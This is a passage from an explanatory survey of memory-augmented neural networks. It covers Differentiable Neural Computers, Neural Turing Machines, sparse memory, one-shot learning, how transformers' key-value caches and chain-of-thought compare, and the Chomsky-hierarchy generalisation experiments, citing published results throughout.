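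*Improving Differentiable Neural Computers* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) identified weaknesses in the mechanisms that these tests did not reveal. Freeing a row lowers its usage number but does not erase its contents, so a content search can still find the old data. Links become blurred if the writes are not sharp, and following several links in succession multiplies the blur.

The content search compares the key with the entire row, including the part that the network is trying to retrieve, so a row can get a low score even when the known part matches exactly. Suppose a row has 16 entries of size 1, the first of which is a tag that marks the start of a sequence. A key that contains only the tag has a cosine similarity of 1/√16, or 0.25, with that row.

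Csordás and Schmidhuber modified the DNC to erase freed rows, sharpen the links and let the controller mask the parts of a row that it was not searching for. They then set a harder task, which required copying up to 14 sequences one after another with a memory of 16 rows. The original DNC failed this task, but a version that erased freed rows and sharpened the links solved it.

### Questions about short stories

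The first large test in the 2016 paper used bAbI, a set of twenty types of synthetic question that researchers had already used to test the memory networks of 2014 and 2015. Graves and colleagues trained a single DNC on all twenty types together, with 10,000 questions of each, and fed it the stories one word at a time. Its mean error was 3.8%, and it failed two types, meaning that its error on each was above 5%. The best earlier network trained on all the types together had a mean error of 7.5% and failed six.

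The 3.8% error rate comes from the best of 20 training runs, which the researchers picked by its score on separate validation questions. Over all 20 runs, the mean error was 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, and the average run failed 11.2 of the twenty question types. *A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering* (2023) gives a mean error of 27.3% for an LSTM. The DNC was therefore better on average too, but a typical run was much worse than the published best. The causes of this variation partly explain the design's limited use.

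One of the two failures, on basic induction, had more to do with the data than with the memory. The best run got 55.1% of these questions wrong. A story might say that Lily is a frog, Bernhard is a frog and Bernhard is yellow, then ask for Lily's colour. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, found that a network can get more than half of the training questions right by picking the most frequent colour and guessing when there is a tie. Gradient descent tends to settle on that shortcut. When they trained an improved DNC first on stories that did not repeat colours or animals, its error on the original questions fell to zero.

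Franke and colleagues also found that the DNC relied on content search to answer bAbI questions and hardly used its temporal links. Removing the link matrix raised the mean error only from 16.7% to 17.6%. The bAbI scores therefore provide little evidence for the part of the design that records order. Later versions were more dependable. Two of the improvements by Csordás and Schmidhuber, the erasing and the masking, reduced the mean error from 16.9% in their own runs of the original DNC to 9.5%, and the 2023 variant averaged 2.5%.

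### Routes and relatives

A second group of tasks used graphs, which are sets of points joined by labelled connections. The network received each connection as a triple, such as (Oxford Circus, Tottenham Court Road, Central line), with the triples in random order. Graves and colleagues trained it only on randomly generated graphs, using a curriculum that began with small graphs and short paths and became harder as the network improved. They then tested it, without retraining, on part of the London Underground map and on an invented family tree.

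In the traversal task, the question gives a starting station and the line to take at each step, and the network must work out the stations. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) puts into words one question that starts at Bond Street and goes one stop on the Central line, four on the Circle line and two on the Jubilee line. The correct route ends back at Bond Street. On random seven-step journeys over a map with 84 connections, the DNC averaged 98.8% accuracy.

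The network used both ways of reading for this task. It wrote each triple to its own row, then wrote the steps of the question. When it answered, one read head followed the temporal links to fetch the steps in order. The other searched by content for a triple with the current station and the required line, and read the destination from the matching row. In a separate test, Graves and colleagues varied the size of the graph and of the memory after training, and found that the network needed about one row for each triple.

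Finding a route was much harder. The shortest-path task gives the network only the start and the end, then ten steps without input in which to plan. The network then outputs one connection at a time, and the researchers limited it to connections that leave the current station. Over all the four-step shortest paths on the Underground map, it found a route of minimum length only 55.3% of the time. The stored map was the same kind as before, so the drop in accuracy reflects the difficulty of searching it. The memory plots suggested that the network explored outward from both ends until it found a connecting path.

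In the family tree task, the network received 54 connections between parents, children and siblings, and had to answer questions such as who Freya's maternal great-uncle is. During training it had learned the meanings of 400 relation labels, each of which stands for a chain of two to five simple connections. It did not receive the chains and had to infer them from the correct answers. On four-step relations, its average accuracy was 81.8%. The labels had the same meanings in training and in the test, so this shows that the network could apply relations it had already learned to a new family, but not that it could learn a new relation from the tree.

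LSTMs made little progress on these tasks. The best one found in an extensive search for good settings reached only 37% accuracy on the first lesson of traversal, the easiest of the three tasks, after almost two million training examples. The DNC reached 98.8% on the last traversal lesson after about one million. The 2016 abstract describes such tasks as inaccessible to networks without external read-write memory, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a comparison with LSTMs.

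### Moving blocks

The last experiment, Mini-SHRDLU, is named after an artificial intelligence program from about 1970 that moved simulated blocks on instruction. A 3 × 3 board holds up to six numbered blocks in columns, and at each turn the network can move the top block of one column to another, or pass. Before its first move, the network receives up to ten goals, each labelled with a letter and made up of up to six constraints, such as "block 4 left of block 1". It is told which goal to carry out only after it has received them all, so it has to store every goal.

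Graves and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, using a score instead of correct answers. The score was the number of constraints satisfied, minus small penalties for mistakes such as trying to pick up a block from an empty column. One DNC chose the moves, and another estimated the future score, which served as a baseline for judging each move.

In 20 training runs of each design, only the DNC completed the curriculum. It still did not solve every problem, and a lesson counted as complete when the network satisfied 85% of the constraints on average. The researchers could often decode the first move from the memory long before the network made it.

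All of these tasks were synthetic and small. The bAbI stories use 156 different words, and the DNC's memory had at most 512 locations. Every task except bAbI depended on a curriculum. Graves and colleagues expected real-world data to require thousands or millions of locations, enough for the memory to hold more information than the controller's weights do.

Franke and colleagues later tested a version of the DNC on real text, with 256 memory locations and no temporal links. The network read CNN news articles, which averaged 775 words, and had to fill in a name missing from a short summary. It got 69.8% right when it processed the text in both directions. Two earlier systems built around LSTMs and attention scored 57% and 63%, and the best model designed specifically for the task scored 77.9%.

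## Why did these machines not become the standard design?

Researchers at the laboratory that built the Neural Turing Machine, including Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, conceded in 2016 that such networks had had "limited success in real world application" (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*). In 2021, de Santana Correia and Colombini's *Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* described networks that use attention throughout as the state of the art in language processing.

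Training memory machines often went wrong, each step needed more computing resources as the memory grew, and the steps had to run one after another. Researchers found a good way to limit the resources needed and partial remedies for the training problems, but running in sequence is part of the design.

### Fragile training

The 2014 paper came without code, so other people had to rebuild the machine from its equations. Collier and Beel found seven public versions. Three of them sometimes failed in training because their gradients became "not a number", the value a computer returns for an operation such as zero divided by zero. Others learned slowly, or their makers did not report how fast they learned.

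The starting contents of the memory caused part of the trouble. Five of the seven versions filled it with random numbers, a choice that had kept Collier and Beel's own machine from learning to copy in the time allowed. On the other two tasks, random contents only slowed learning. With a small constant in every entry instead, the machine learned associative recall 5.3 times as fast and repeat copy 1.35 times as fast. It then learned all three tasks about as quickly as the 2014 paper had reported. However, these results are medians of ten runs, which would be much the same even if four of the runs had failed.

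A well-trained machine can be very accurate. In *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, Aleš (2016) trained the original design to copy sequences of up to 20 vectors and tested it on 10,000 sequences at each of several lengths. To ensure that no test sequence had appeared in training, Aleš trained only on sequences with unequal numbers of ones and zeros and tested only on sequences with equal numbers. The 2014 machine had slipped by a whole vector at length 120. At that length, 36 of Aleš's 10,000 copies contained an error, and each error was a single bit.

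For the repeat copy task, the machine was trained on up to 10 vectors and 10 repeats. In tests, it made errors on 78 of 10,000 sequences when copying 20 vectors ten times, 4,418 when copying 10 vectors twenty times, and only 104 when copying 20 vectors twenty times. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a general procedure for counting repeats.

Aleš attributes the difficulty of training to depth. Backpropagation treats every time step as another layer, so copying 20 vectors means sending the learning signal back through about 40 steps, each with its own addressing calculation. The report gives figures for trained networks but not the number of failed attempts. The DNC's results on the bAbI questions are better evidence of unreliability, since its mean error over 20 runs was more than four times that of the best run.

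### How far the repairs went

Csordás and Schmidhuber traced some of the DNC's errors to its addressing, and their three repairs show how small details could spoil a search.

The first repair is a mask, a set of numbers between 0.1 and 1 that the controller produces for each search, one for every entry in a row. The network multiplies both the key and the stored rows by these numbers before comparing them. In the earlier example, a row of 16 entries of size 1 had a similarity of only 0.25 to a key that contained just its tag. A mask of 1 on the tag and 0.1 everywhere else raises the similarity to about 0.93. The minimum is 0.1 because a mask of 0 would cut off the learning signal to the entries it hides.

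Erasing a freed row works because it reduces the row's similarity score to almost nothing. Shrinking a row normally leaves its score unchanged, since cosine similarity ignores length. But when the row is nearly empty, the small constant that prevents division by zero outweighs the row's length and lowers the score.

Csordás and Schmidhuber applied the sharpening exponent from the 2014 Neural Turing Machine to the temporal links. Without it, their network barely used the forward links when repeating a sequence and searched by content instead. Sharpening made the network follow the links in every block, but it also made associative recall worse. On bAbI, the version with the lowest error, 9.5%, did not use sharpening, and the version with all three repairs had an error of 11.0%.

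The best version's results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points instead of 5.2. It still got 54% of the basic induction questions wrong, 40% of those on relative positions and 41% of those on finding a path. On path finding the standard deviation was 35 points, so some runs had probably learned the task while others had learned almost nothing.

### The cost of touching every row

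Blurred access requires computation for every row, and training also needs storage that grows with the size of the memory. Backpropagation goes through the steps in reverse and uses the memory's contents at each one, so a straightforward program keeps a full copy for every step. Rae and colleagues found that, over 100 steps, a Neural Turing Machine needed about 30 MiB of working storage with 64 rows and 29 GiB with 64,000.

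Their alternative, sparse access memory, reads only the few rows that best match the query, usually four or eight. To find them without checking every row, it keeps an approximate index of the memory, which groups similar vectors together. The time for a search then grows with the logarithm of the number of rows. A write goes either to the rows that the network has just read or to the row that has gone unused for longest:

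w(i) = α [γ q(i) + (1 − γ) u(i)]

Here q is the previous read weighting, and u is 1 for the longest-unused row and 0 for the rest. The gate γ controls whether the network updates the rows it previously read or writes to the unused row, and α controls how strongly it writes. The network clears the unused row before writing to it.

Because each step changes only a few rows, the program can keep one copy of the memory and a list of the changes. During backpropagation it undoes the changes one by one, restoring the memory's contents at each earlier step. The 100 steps with 64,000 rows then took 7.8 MiB in addition to the memory itself. With a million rows, one forward and backward pass took 7 milliseconds, compared with 12 seconds for the Neural Turing Machine.

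Sparsity helped the DNC even at small memory sizes, because the DNC's link matrix grows with the square of the number of rows. At about 2,000 rows, a sparse version ran roughly 440 times faster than the original and used about 240 times less storage.

Sparse access did not harm learning in the experiments, even though the rows that were not selected received no learning signal. Rae and colleagues found that the sparse machine learned to copy about as well as the original, and learned associative recall and sorting faster. After training on recall sequences up to 10,000 long, it could handle sequences of 200,000. The sparse DNC passed 19 of the 20 bAbI question types. Researchers therefore had a way to use very large memories by the end of 2016, so the resources a large memory requires cannot by themselves explain why the design failed to spread.

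Zaremba and Sutskever had also avoided this cost a year earlier by using discrete head moves, but their model learned much less well. With an ordinary LSTM controller, it solved two of five tasks. It solved all five only after they added direct paths that carry symbols from the input to the memory and the output, a change that suits few tasks other than rearranging symbols.

The model also did not use its external memory on four of the five tasks, because it could move back and forth over its input. Without a curriculum it managed only sequences of about five symbols, and sorting and long addition remained too hard.

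### One step after another

Each step of a Neural Turing Machine depends on its last read from memory, which depends on earlier writes, and so on back to the start. The machine therefore has to finish step 99 before it can begin step 100, in both training and use, even if the whole input is known in advance.

A transformer in training has no such chain along the text. It has every token from the start, so each layer can calculate all the queries, keys and values together in a few large matrix multiplications. At each position, it gives later tokens a weight of zero so that the prediction can't use the word being predicted. It learns from its predictions at every position in a single pass.

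To process a text of 1,000 tokens, a Neural Turing Machine takes 1,000 steps in order, while a transformer with 24 layers takes 24. The transformer does far more arithmetic. It makes about 12 million comparisons between queries and keys, even with only one attention head per layer, while a machine with 128 memory rows and two heads makes 256,000 comparisons between keys and rows. But graphics processors carry out large matrix multiplications in parallel, so the extra arithmetic can take less time than the longer chain of steps.

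The memory machines likely failed to displace the LSTM in their first years because they were fragile, needed a lot of computation, and brought no large gain on practical tasks. Sequential training can't explain that failure, because the LSTM also has to run step by step, and it was the standard network for translation and speech recognition when the memory machines appeared. Sequential training does help to explain why the transformer, which arrived in 2017, overtook both designs.

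Some problems need successive lookups in any architecture. To answer "What colour is Brian?" from a story, a network may have to find that Brian is a lion, then find another lion, then that lion's colour. Csordás and Schmidhuber point out that each lookup needs the result of the one before, and they gave their network three blank steps before every answer. A transformer does such lookups in successive layers, so its depth limits how many it can do for one token.

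Faria and Candido Junior's parallelizable machine of 2026 keeps the tape-like memory but gives up searching it by content.

### Learning from a single example

Learned memory had one clear success outside the copying tasks. Ordinary training changes the weights slowly, over many examples, whereas a network with a memory can store a new example in one step. *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016) tested this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each.

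In each episode, the network saw 50 drawings of five characters in random order and had to label each one. The correct label for a drawing arrived with the next drawing. Santoro and colleagues assigned new labels in every episode, so the network could not learn in its weights which label belonged to which character. It had to hold a drawing until its label arrived, store the two together, and retrieve them when a similar drawing appeared. After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers fixed the weights and tested the network on characters it had never seen.

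| Correct answers | 2nd drawing of a character | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with external memory | 82.8% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| People | 57.3% | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| LSTM | 49.5% | 63.6% | 62.5% |

The people did the task without notes and could not look back at earlier drawings, so their scores reflect the limits of short-term memory as well as their ability to recognise characters.

This network addressed its memory differently from the 2014 Neural Turing Machine. It could not shift from one row to the next, and it wrote either to the rows it had just read or to the least used ones. Sparse access memory later adopted a similar rule. With fifteen characters per episode and longer labels, the network identified 62.6% of characters correctly at their second drawing. The same network with the 2014 addressing got 35.4%. Moving step by step through the rows helps little when the order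 of the examples carries no information.

The researchers emptied the memory between episodes. When they left the old contents in place, the network learned much more slowly with five characters per episode, although in one setting with ten characters it did about as well as it had with emptied memory.

In *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017), Kaiser, Nachum and colleagues built a memory that never needs emptying. Its keys are activations from a layer of the network, its values are correct answers, and each entry has an age. If the key nearest to a new query gives the right answer, a fixed rule averages that key with the query. Otherwise, the rule replaces one of the oldest entries with the query and the correct answer. The lookup is not differentiable, so a separate loss trains the network to place each query closer to a key with the right answer than to one with a wrong answer.

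After one drawing of each of five new characters, this system identified further drawings with 98.4% accuracy. With twenty characters, its accuracy was 95.0%. Santoro and colleagues reported 82.8%, but the comparison is unfair because their network lacked the convolutional layers that help with images. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) is a closer comparison. It uses attention to compare a new image with all the labelled examples and does not learn how to write to memory. It scored 98.1% with five characters and 93.8% with twenty.

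Kaiser and colleagues also added their memory to a large English–German translation system. On the full test, its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose only from 23.25 to 23.29. They then stored every other test sentence and its correct translation in the memory, without changing the weights, and the score on the remaining sentences rose from 23.16 to 23.60. The system could also translate a rare name such as Dostoevsky, which the version without memory left in its English spelling.

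Within two years, the best results in one-shot classification came from systems that still looked up examples by content but no longer learned where to write them. The transformer also looks up information by content without learning where to write it.

### The key-value cache beside the memory of 2014

A transformer's key-value cache does much of what the Neural Turing Machine's memory did. The table sets out the two procedures.

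| | Neural Turing Machine | Transformer with a key-value cache |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | A write head chooses rows, erases and adds | Each layer appends a key and a value for every token |
| Matching | Cosine similarity between the key and the whole row, times β | Dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the key's length |
| Using position | The head can shift from its previous weighting | The vectors carry information about position; each search starts afresh |
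| Reading | Weighted sum of rows | Weighted sum of values |
| Changing an entry | Possible at every step | Never |
| Size | Fixed while the machine runs | Grows with every token |

A transformer's matching step is almost the same, but a dot product has no upper limit, so the model can sharpen a search without β by producing a query with larger numbers. Separate keys and values also remove the problem that Csordás and Schmidhuber fixed with masks, because the comparison excludes the content to be retrieved.

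Appending makes storage much simpler. The model doesn't have to find a free row, and it can't damage an old entry with a stray write. It also doesn't have to learn to store information long before it proves useful, which was one of the hardest things to teach the older machines by gradient descent. Since no entry depends on an earlier read by the same layer, the model can calculate all of a layer's entries together during training.

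A growing record can replace some uses of rewriting, such as the counters that the Neural Turing Machine seemed to keep in the n-gram task. Suppose the latest five bits have occurred four times before, and were followed by a one three times and a zero once. If a transformer layer's query matches those four places equally, and its values are the bits that followed, the layer returns their average, 0.75. If a fixed entry with the value 0.5 matches equally well, the average becomes 3.5 / 5, or 0.7, which is the best possible prediction. This shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

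The drawback is that the cache keeps everything written to it. If a program changes one variable 1,000 times, a rewritable memory can keep just the current value in one row. The cache holds all 1,000 values, and the model has to identify the latest one every time it uses the variable.

Storage also grows. A model with 32 layers, with keys and values of 4,096 numbers each at two bytes per number, adds about half a megabyte per token, or 52 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Many models reduce this by sharing keys and values within a layer, but the total still grows with the text. The 2014 Neural Turing Machine's memory held 2,560 numbers regardless of input length.

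### Did attention make explicit memory unnecessary?

Attention and memory overlap, although the question assumes they are alternatives. De Santana Correia and Colombini classify the Neural Turing Machine as an attention model that divides its attention over all the cells of its memory. Similarly, Kaiser and colleagues describe attention in a recurrent network as a large memory with content-based addressing. The transformer dropped the controller's ability to choose where to write and what to erase.

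This was a small loss for many of the tasks researchers used at the time. Franke and colleagues had found that the DNC answered the bAbI questions mainly by searching memory by content, and the one-shot systems did well with fixed rules for writing to memory. When everything relevant fits in the context window and seldom changes, a complete record with a good search is often enough.

However, attention over the current input does not help with material from earlier inputs. Kaiser and colleagues tested this with a table that assigned an arbitrary number to each of about 16,000 numbers. Each input contained one number from the table, written in base 4 and surrounded by irrelevant letters, and the network had to replace it with its assigned number. An LSTM network with attention memorized its training examples but got only 0.9% of new strings right. With the added memory, the same kind of network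 got 35.2% right, and a different architecture improved from 12.2% to 71.3%.

The attention in that experiment covered a single string, and the network was small. A transformer could look up the relevant pairs if they were in its window, but the training set had 40,000 strings of up to 40 symbols each. That is up to 1.6 million symbols, far more than the windows of early transformers could hold. Later researchers gave transformers a nearest-neighbour lookup for text beyond the window, and others revived the kind of memory that a model rewrites as it runs.

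## Does addressable memory let a network learn algorithms that others cannot?

A network can represent an algorithm if some setting of its weights would carry it out, but training may not find that setting. In the 2014 copying tests, the Neural Turing Machine still worked on sequences much longer than those it was trained on, and the LSTM did not. This is evidence about what training finds, whereas theorists have mostly studied what networks can represent. External memory seems less important for representation, because a recurrent network does not need it if its numbers are precise enough.

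### A tape inside two numbers

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. About 1,000 units are enough to build a single network that can run any program.

The proof stores a whole stack, a list that gives access only to its top item, in the activation of a single unit. As *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains, the stored bits become the digits of a fraction in base 4. In the usual version, a 0 becomes the digit 1 and a 1 becomes the digit 3, starting from the top of the stack. A stack that holds 1, 0, 1 is then 0.313 in base 4, or 55/64. If q is this number, the network can use the stack as follows:

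- To push a bit b, replace q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.
- To pop the top bit b, replace q with 4q − (2b + 1).
- To read the top bit, calculate 4q − 2 and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Popping the top bit from 55/64 gives 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4 and stands for the remaining bits 0, 1. The network's units can do all of this because it takes only multiplication, addition and clipping. Two stacks make a tape, with one holding the symbols to the left of the head and the other holding the rest. To move the head, the network pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other.

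The construction needs numbers of unlimited precision. Each stored bit takes up two binary places, so a standard 32-bit number, which has 24 significant binary digits, can hold only about twelve bits. The construction also needs unlimited time, whereas recurrent networks ordinarily take one step per input symbol (*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, 2021). According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), simple recurrent networks with on-off units, finite precision and a fixed number of operations per symbol can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and no other memory.

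A Neural Turing Machine with a fixed memory is, like a laptop, strictly a finite automaton. Its 128 rows of 20 numbers, at 32 bits each, hold 81,920 bits, and its controller and heads add a finite number more. An automaton that copies 20 vectors of eight bits needs a different state for each of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, but "write each vector and move forward" is a short rule that still works with more rows. A useful test is therefore whether training finds a rule that works on longer inputs, with more memory if necessary.

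### Three levels of difficulty

Researchers can use the Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, to choose tasks for such a test. It classifies formal languages (sets of strings that follow exact rules) by the simplest machine that can recognise them. The machines all have a finite set of states but differ in what memory they have besides those states.

| Level | Extra memory | Example task |
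|---|---|---|
| Regular | None | Say whether a string has an even number of 1s (parity) |
| Context-free | A stack | Output a string in reverse |
| Context-sensitive | A tape limited by the length of the input | Output a string twice |
| Recursively enumerable | An unlimited tape | Recognise descriptions of programs that eventually stop |

Computing parity takes only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Reversing a string requires remembering all of it, but a stack is enough because the last symbol stored is the first one needed. Outputting the string twice in its original order is harder, since the first symbol needed is at the bottom of the stack. A tape lets the machine return to the start and read the string again.

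### Stacks that gradient descent can train

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, made a stack differentiable by blending its operations. The controller assigns probabilities to pushing and popping, and the new top item is the push probability times a new value plus the pop probability times the item that was second. Every deeper item is a similar blend of its two neighbours. They trained networks on patterns such as a run of a's followed by equally many b's, with runs shorter than 20, and tested them on runs of up to 60. The stack network predicted every length correctly on four of five counting patterns, while an LSTM did so on three. The stack network also succeeded on the fifth after they rounded its operations to definite choices, which prevented small errors from building up through blending. The harder tasks needed repeated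 training from new random weights. Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, built similar stacks, along with queues and double-ended queues, which allow access at both ends. These networks often generalised perfectly to inputs well beyond those in training.

### Fifteen tasks on longer inputs

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on fifteen tasks from the first three levels of the hierarchy. They trained the models on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They scored each model by the percentage of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test lengths, and counted 90% or more as success. For each type of network, they reported the best result from ten random starting points and several training settings, which shows whether a network can learn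 the task at all but not how often it does.

They added a stack like Joulin and Mikolov's to one simple recurrent network and a tape to another. The tape head could write and then stay in place or move one cell, or it could jump left or right by exactly the length of the input. The head could not search by content, so the tape network is related to the Neural Turing Machine but does not test the 2014 design.

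| Task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic with brackets | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Output a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
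| Sort a string of five symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| **Tasks passed, out of 15** | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

*Best scores in per cent. Guessing gives 20% on arithmetic and sorting, and 50% on the other tasks shown.*

The networks with memory roughly matched the levels that theory assigns to them. The stack network learned the expected method for reversing a string: it pushed symbols until the input ended and then popped them. On parity, which needs no memory, it did not use the stack. LSTMs could sort because the strings contained only five different symbols, so counting each one was enough. No network learned multiplication, probably because the usual method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length, while these networks could take only a few steps per symbol.

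The tape network's lead depends partly on counting only the best runs. When scores were averaged over the random starting points, the tape and stack networks each passed six tasks. The tape network averaged 90.0% on outputting a string twice and 74.3% on addition. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) points out that the tape network's best scores also used a jump by the input's length, which the designers built in to help it return to the start of a string, whereas the 2014 Neural Turing Machine had to learn how to return.

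In a smaller experiment, *Learning Numeracy* (Castellini, 2019) trained Neural Turing Machines of the 2014 design to add binary numbers of up to 8 bits and tested them on numbers of up to 48 bits. With a feedforward controller, the machine made far fewer errors on long numbers than a plain LSTM with 22 times as many parameters. With an LSTM controller, it did slightly worse than the plain LSTM. The memory therefore helped only when the machine used it for the sum, and the LSTM controller appeared to rely increasingly on its own hidden state instead.

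### Why the transformers failed

The transformers passed only two of the fifteen tasks and did no better than chance on parity. Delétang and colleagues gave two reasons. Transformers need extra numbers that mark each token's position, and on longer inputs these numbers take values that did not occur in training. Attention also computes averages, so a layer that attends equally to every symbol gets the proportion of 1s rather than their count. One extra 1 changes this proportion by 1/40 in a string of 40 symbols but by only 1/500 in a string of 500. The researchers also tried up to 25 layers and ten times as much training, but the scores generally did not improve.

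These transformers had to produce the whole output at once. In a further test, Delétang and colleagues let them generate it one symbol at a time and see what they had already written, as language models do. The best transformer then duplicated strings with 100% accuracy, and the average was 92.7%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that transformers cannot duplicate a string much longer than those in training. The transformers still failed to reverse strings, with 53.5% accuracy, and their accuracy on addition rose only to 69.0%.

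### The limits of a single pass

Theorists have proved limits on transformers that answer immediately, and these limits hold for any weights. Such a transformer has a fixed depth, so it can't perform more sequential steps when the input is longer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that essentially all known results place these transformers inside a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits can solve the problems in this class with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on.

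Some problems that need a long chain of dependent steps, such as tracking five cups through a long series of swaps, are believed to lie outside TC⁰. A finite automaton can track the cups with 120 states, one for each arrangement. A transformer that answers in one pass cannot do this for inputs of every length unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that most theorists believe is larger.

Parity, however, is in TC⁰. One layer of gates can check whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. Adding the answers with alternating signs, starting with a plus, gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even count. The proven limit therefore does not explain why the transformers in the 2022 experiments failed at parity.

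### Written intermediate steps

A language model can get round the limit by writing down intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each new token depends on earlier ones, so the model gains sequential steps by writing more. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length n:

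| Number of written steps | What the transformer can represent |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Little more than with no steps |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive level |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

With about n² steps, a transformer can determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links, and with no limit on the number of steps, it can simulate any Turing machine.

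In the proof, the transformer writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer never stores the tape. To read a cell, it computes the head's current position from all the earlier moves, then attends to the most recent step at which the head was in the same place. The token from that step contains the symbol the machine wrote there. The transformer can therefore simulate a rewritable memory by only adding tokens.

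Attention averages the moves, which gives the head's position h divided by the number of tokens i. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the i by scaling the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) to length 1, which leaves a vector that depends only on h. The dot product of two of these vectors is 1 if the positions are the same and less than 1 otherwise.

The dot product for cells 3 and 4 is about 0.997, but for cells 100 and 101 it is only 0.000000005 below 1, a difference too small to represent with 32-bit numbers. The proof therefore assumes that numerical precision increases slowly as the text gets longer and that attention uses only the best match. It also requires small changes to the standard transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions do not imply that a transformer can learn to use written steps well.

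### A language model with an outside store

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, took a trained model and left its weights alone. A model that always gives the same output for the same text, and can read only a limited amount of text, is a finite automaton. Schuurmans connected such a model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM with 540 billion parameters, to an external memory of named entries that hold text or whole numbers. An ordinary program repeats the following cycle:

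1. Fetch the current instruction from memory and insert the stored values that it refers to.
2. Give the resulting text to the language model.
3. Search the model's output for assignments, such as a new value for a named entry, and carry them out in memory.

The memory has one entry for each cell of the tape and another for the position of the head. Schuurmans wrote instructions that imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The one he chose has only 15 states and two symbols. Each state has an instruction with a short conditional for the model to work out. In state A, for example, the model has to reply that the symbol stays the same and the head moves right, and that the next state is B if the symbol is 0 or A if it is 1.

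The proof checks every combination of state and symbol. There are 15 × 2 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model answered each one correctly. Because it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, every later cycle will also be correct, however long the computation runs. The tape can grow without limit in external memory while the model processes only one short prompt at a time.

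This establishes what the combined system can compute, but the language model contributes so little that a 29-line table could replace it. The surrounding program stores the tape, finds the right cell and adds 1 to or subtracts 1 from the head's position. Schuurmans wrote the algorithm, so the result doesn't show that a model would devise one or learn to manage a memory from examples. He also found the model's behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

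*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) describes the need for a program between the model and its memory as a weakness of this result. It argues that a language model can be universal without an outside memory, by continuing to generate text, although additions such as memory are useful in practice. In principle, then, a network needs a growing record, but its own output can be that record.

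### Does structured memory still lead?

Researchers have continued to build structured memory into networks, including transformers. *StackTrans* (2025) places differentiable stacks between a transformer's layers, on the grounds that ordinary transformers struggle to learn the rules of formal languages from examples alone. Its tests include Delétang and colleagues' tasks and natural language. The strongest recent result for external memory is still the 100-fold increase in length in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. The increase in the 2022 experiments was 12.5-fold, though the tasks and training were different.

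Recent work also strengthens the case that transformers can learn algorithms without an added memory. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) claims perfect generalisation to longer inputs for tiny transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, which gives them more sequential steps without more weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses a question that Merrill and Sabharwal left open, which is whether a transformer can learn the steps it is able to represent.

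Structured memory probably still has the advantage when a small network must learn an exact procedure from short examples, with no intermediate steps to imitate. For the networks that do best, people have usually chosen a type of memory that suits the task, and sometimes the operations too. For example, a stack helps a network reverse a string, and people chose it for that reason, but the same network scored 52.8% when it had to output the string twice.

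## How does a Memorizing Transformer look up what it has read?

A Memorizing Transformer can search stored keys and values from text it read earlier that is now outside its context window. In *Memorizing Transformers* (2022), Wu, Rabe and colleagues added this search to one attention layer of an otherwise ordinary language model. An earlier system had used a lookup table to improve a transformer's predictions without changing its weights.

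### A table of contexts and next words

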